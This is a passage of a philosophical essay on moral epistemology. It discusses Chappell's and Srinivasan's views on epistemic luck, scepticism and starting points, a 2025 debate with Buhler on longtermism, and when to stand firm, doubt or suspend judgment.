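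The account lets Chappell separate two kinds of luck. Suppose two women believe that slavery is wrong. One had parents who taught her to notice other people's suffering, and the other believes whatever her horoscope tells her, which this week happened to condemn slavery. The first woman was lucky to acquire a good way of thinking, which now leads her to the truth without further luck. The second has a bad way of thinking that happened to give the right answer. Only the second kind of luck counts against a belief. If you learn that you could easily have had a worse mind, Chappell thinks the right response is "Thank goodness I didn't!"

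He has also defended this with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The duplicate would be a great mathematician however unlikely his origin. That seems right, but other mathematicians could check his proofs, whereas someone checking a moral judgment has to rely on minds with much the same history as her own.

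#### Srinivasan on luck and evidence

Srinivasan also thinks that people can need luck to gain philosophical knowledge. She examines five arguments for scepticism about philosophy that start from the accidental origins of our judgments, and finds that each depends on disputed claims about knowledge or justification. The sceptic's acceptance of those claims presumably has accidental origins too. Srinivasan remarks that whether people accept one of the claims probably depends a good deal on whether they studied at Oxford.

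One of the arguments, which is close to Street's lottery, is that given only how we came to believe something, the probability that it is true may be no better than even. Srinivasan compares this with hearing that Liz is in Hawaii from Mary, who tells the truth half the time. The probability that Liz is there is 50 per cent on Mary's word alone, but much lower if you have just seen Liz in Oxford. Similarly, if we may count the badness of pain itself as evidence, we have more to go on than the origin of our belief that pain is bad. The sceptic says we may count only the fact that we *believe* it is bad. Srinivasan follows Timothy Williamson in warning against always letting sceptics decide what counts as evidence, since the same move would leave us unable to use anything we see.

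Srinivasan thinks the most promising sceptical argument is that our methods could easily have given us different answers. If you got a sum right by guessing, you didn't know the answer, because guessing could easily have given you a wrong one. Whether this applies to ethics depends on how we describe the method. If the method is to believe whatever seems obvious after careful thought, Caligula uses it too, and it looks very unreliable. If the method is to think carefully *starting from sympathy for others*, he doesn't use it, and his mistakes don't count against it. Chappell prefers the narrower description. But if we describe methods narrowly enough, every true belief comes from a reliable method, and Srinivasan sees no neutral way to decide how narrow the description should be.

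She also describes a friend, Robert, whose judgment you have always trusted. You discover that he thinks homosexuality is immoral, and after a long discussion you find that he has no argument for this, only a strong intuition. Srinivasan thinks you should conclude that his judgment is impaired on this subject, even though your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality isn't immoral. Most of her readers will probably agree, but Robert could reason about you in the same way.

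### What Caligula can say

Caligula could use Chappell's argument to defend his own starting point. He could agree that moral views aren't all equally likely to be true, and find it overwhelmingly more likely that other people's suffering is good than that it is bad. He could accept that natural causes gave him this conviction and still hold that this doesn't change the odds. He could also grant that with different parents he might have turned out kind, and consider himself lucky that he didn't.

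Chappell accepts that the two outlooks are alike in structure. He defends the conditional claim that if a person started in the right place, neither the causes of her beliefs nor the existence of other coherent outlooks need stop her from knowing moral truths. This claim is just as true when Caligula makes it. Caligula goes wrong only when he adds that he did start in the right place, and nothing in Chappell's defence could show him that he didn't.

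The conditional is still worth having, because it gives Chappell a good answer to Street's argument that realists are committed to thinking they are probably wrong. But he has no answer for a reader who wants to find out whether she is one of the fortunate people, and if irreparable error is possible, no answer could work for every such reader.

Default trust seems to allow everyone to keep their considered judgments, including Caligula, who has found no reason by his own standards to give them up. But on the account of fitting psychologies, his moral beliefs are unjustified. Chappell can hold both views because keeping a belief may involve no blunder even when the belief is substantively irrational. So a person can be sure only that she commits no blunder in trusting her starting points. Whether her beliefs are justified depends on what those starting points are.

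#### Why isn't this scepticism?

Since nobody can tell who has been lucky, the sceptical reader of *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* thought scepticism "exactly the right attitude".

Chappell joked that it seemed that way because the reader was prone to excessive scepticism. He then proposed that you should revise a judgment only if you have some reason to think an alternative is rationally superior. The existence of an alternative that nobody can disprove is not such a reason. He said sceptics have a worry, which people shouldn't confuse with a reason.

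Chappell's principle works well against someone who demands that we abandon a belief merely because we can't prove it, but it doesn't settle how confident we should be. Suppose a woman gives her own theory of free will a probability of 30 per cent and each of seven rivals 10 per cent. She has no reason to think any particular rival is better, so the principle seems to let her keep her theory. Yet she thinks it is probably false. Chappell can correctly reply that nothing forces her to give it only 30 per cent. But if that is her honest estimate, she should treat the theory as the best available guess rather than simply believe it.

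### A dispute that came down to starting points

In an online debate in 2025, Chappell and another writer traced a disagreement back to starting points of this kind. Longtermists think that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Most of them think that reducing the risk of human extinction would be good for the long run. Buhler (2025) argued in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* that this opinion depends on judgment calls. So many unknown factors matter, including whether there are aliens, that two experts who have considered every argument could still disagree because they weigh the considerations differently. He suspected that evolution might explain the optimists' judgment calls, since people who like the idea of more people tend to have more children.

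One commenter in the discussion below *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* asked for evidence, saying that nobody had shown such beliefs to be heritable and that it was just as easy to invent a story in which evolution favoured pessimists. Chappell objected that if it is good for there to be more people, then a process that disposes us to think so disposes us to believe something true. This objection doesn't depend on the facts about evolution.

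Buhler asked Chappell to imagine a woman called Alice who favours having more people only because this belief helped her ancestors to reproduce. Buhler argued that even if Alice was right, it would surely be only by luck. Chappell replied that philosophical truths cause nothing, so the causes of *every* philosophical belief have nothing to do with whether it is true. If that were enough to discredit Alice's belief, it would also discredit Buhler's own philosophical beliefs.

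Buhler then asked whether, if the two of them had laid out every possible consideration and still disagreed, the only remaining question would be whose judgment calls tracked the truth. Chappell thought there would probably be nothing left to discuss, because each of them would answer that question based on what he believed the truth to be. Buhler asked whether the choice of starting points was then arbitrary. Chappell said this would follow only if a good reason had to be one that everybody could recognize. Each of them could believe he had good reasons, though perhaps only one would be right about that. Buhler said he was glad they had found the crux.

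The two men agreed about what an impasse would look like, but they hadn't reached one about extinction. Buhler's question began by supposing that they had considered everything, but other people in the discussion were still clearing up ordinary confusions. One pointed out that "would it be bad if everyone died?" conflates the harm to those who die with the absence of future generations, and that it is easier to be unsure about the second. People who think only their starting points divide them may have stopped too early, as Richard Cartwright suspected of philosophers in general.

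Another commenter proposed avoiding the judgment calls by assigning a wide range of probabilities, say 20 to 80 per cent, to the claim that humanity's survival is good. The commenter would refuse to narrow the range without evidence, because anything more precise would be arbitrary. Chappell answered that suspending judgment is better than judging badly but worse than judging well, so it isn't automatically the more responsible choice. The commenter still wanted to know why an intuition about something so remote and enormous should count as evidence, but soon withdrew from the argument.

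### Standing firm, doubting and suspending judgment

The case for standing firm is strongest when a judgment is more certain than anything a sceptic could use against it. Chappell is surer that people shouldn't torture each other for fun than that we must explain our reliability, as Street demands, and most people would agree. Few are that sure of any view about sentences that are true by their meaning alone, so Cohen's whim gives him much more reason to doubt his view of those than it would to doubt that torture is wrong.

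It makes sense to lower one's confidence when there is a sign, by one's own standards, that something has gone wrong. Philosophers have such a sign if they know that their colleagues' verdicts on two trolley cases depend on the order of the cases, and Elga and Vavova would both tell them to be less sure of their own verdicts. But lower confidence wouldn't necessarily improve someone who started from the wrong place. If Caligula's confidence that suffering is good fell from 99 to 80 per cent, he would probably act as he did before.

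Srinivasan considers suspending judgment, as the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended. The old objection is that someone who believes nothing can't do anything. Michael Frede answers that we can have a view without also claiming that it is true. Srinivasan finds this answer interesting but isn't sure that it is what Sextus meant. On Frede's account, a philosopher could go on arguing about free will from whatever seems plausible to her. This may suit people who study free will, but it is less useful to someone who finds an injured child by the road, because suspending judgment for long enough amounts to leaving her there.

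A profession can also defend many incompatible theories at once, which its members can't do individually. In *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism*, Chappell says that philosophy needs advocates for all the options, and that a consensus isn't worth having if it exists only because people have overlooked a coherent alternative. If everyone adopts the most popular theory and it is false, nobody is right. Splitting into groups that work on different theories guarantees that most of them will be wrong, but makes it more likely that somebody understands the true one, even though it doesn't show any of them which one that is. It also requires philosophers to take an interest in views they think mistaken, which they can do without giving up their own.

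Believing that you were lucky in your starting points and that others weren't can sound arrogant, especially if the lucky people all come from one culture or one university. Srinivasan suspects that this discomfort explains much of the appeal of scepticism. She replies that people deserve neither praise nor blame for how fortunate their upbringing was. She adds that who knows the truth is a separate question from how people should treat each other's claims to know it. Someone can be confident that she is right about homosexuality and Robert is wrong, and still owe him a fair hearing.
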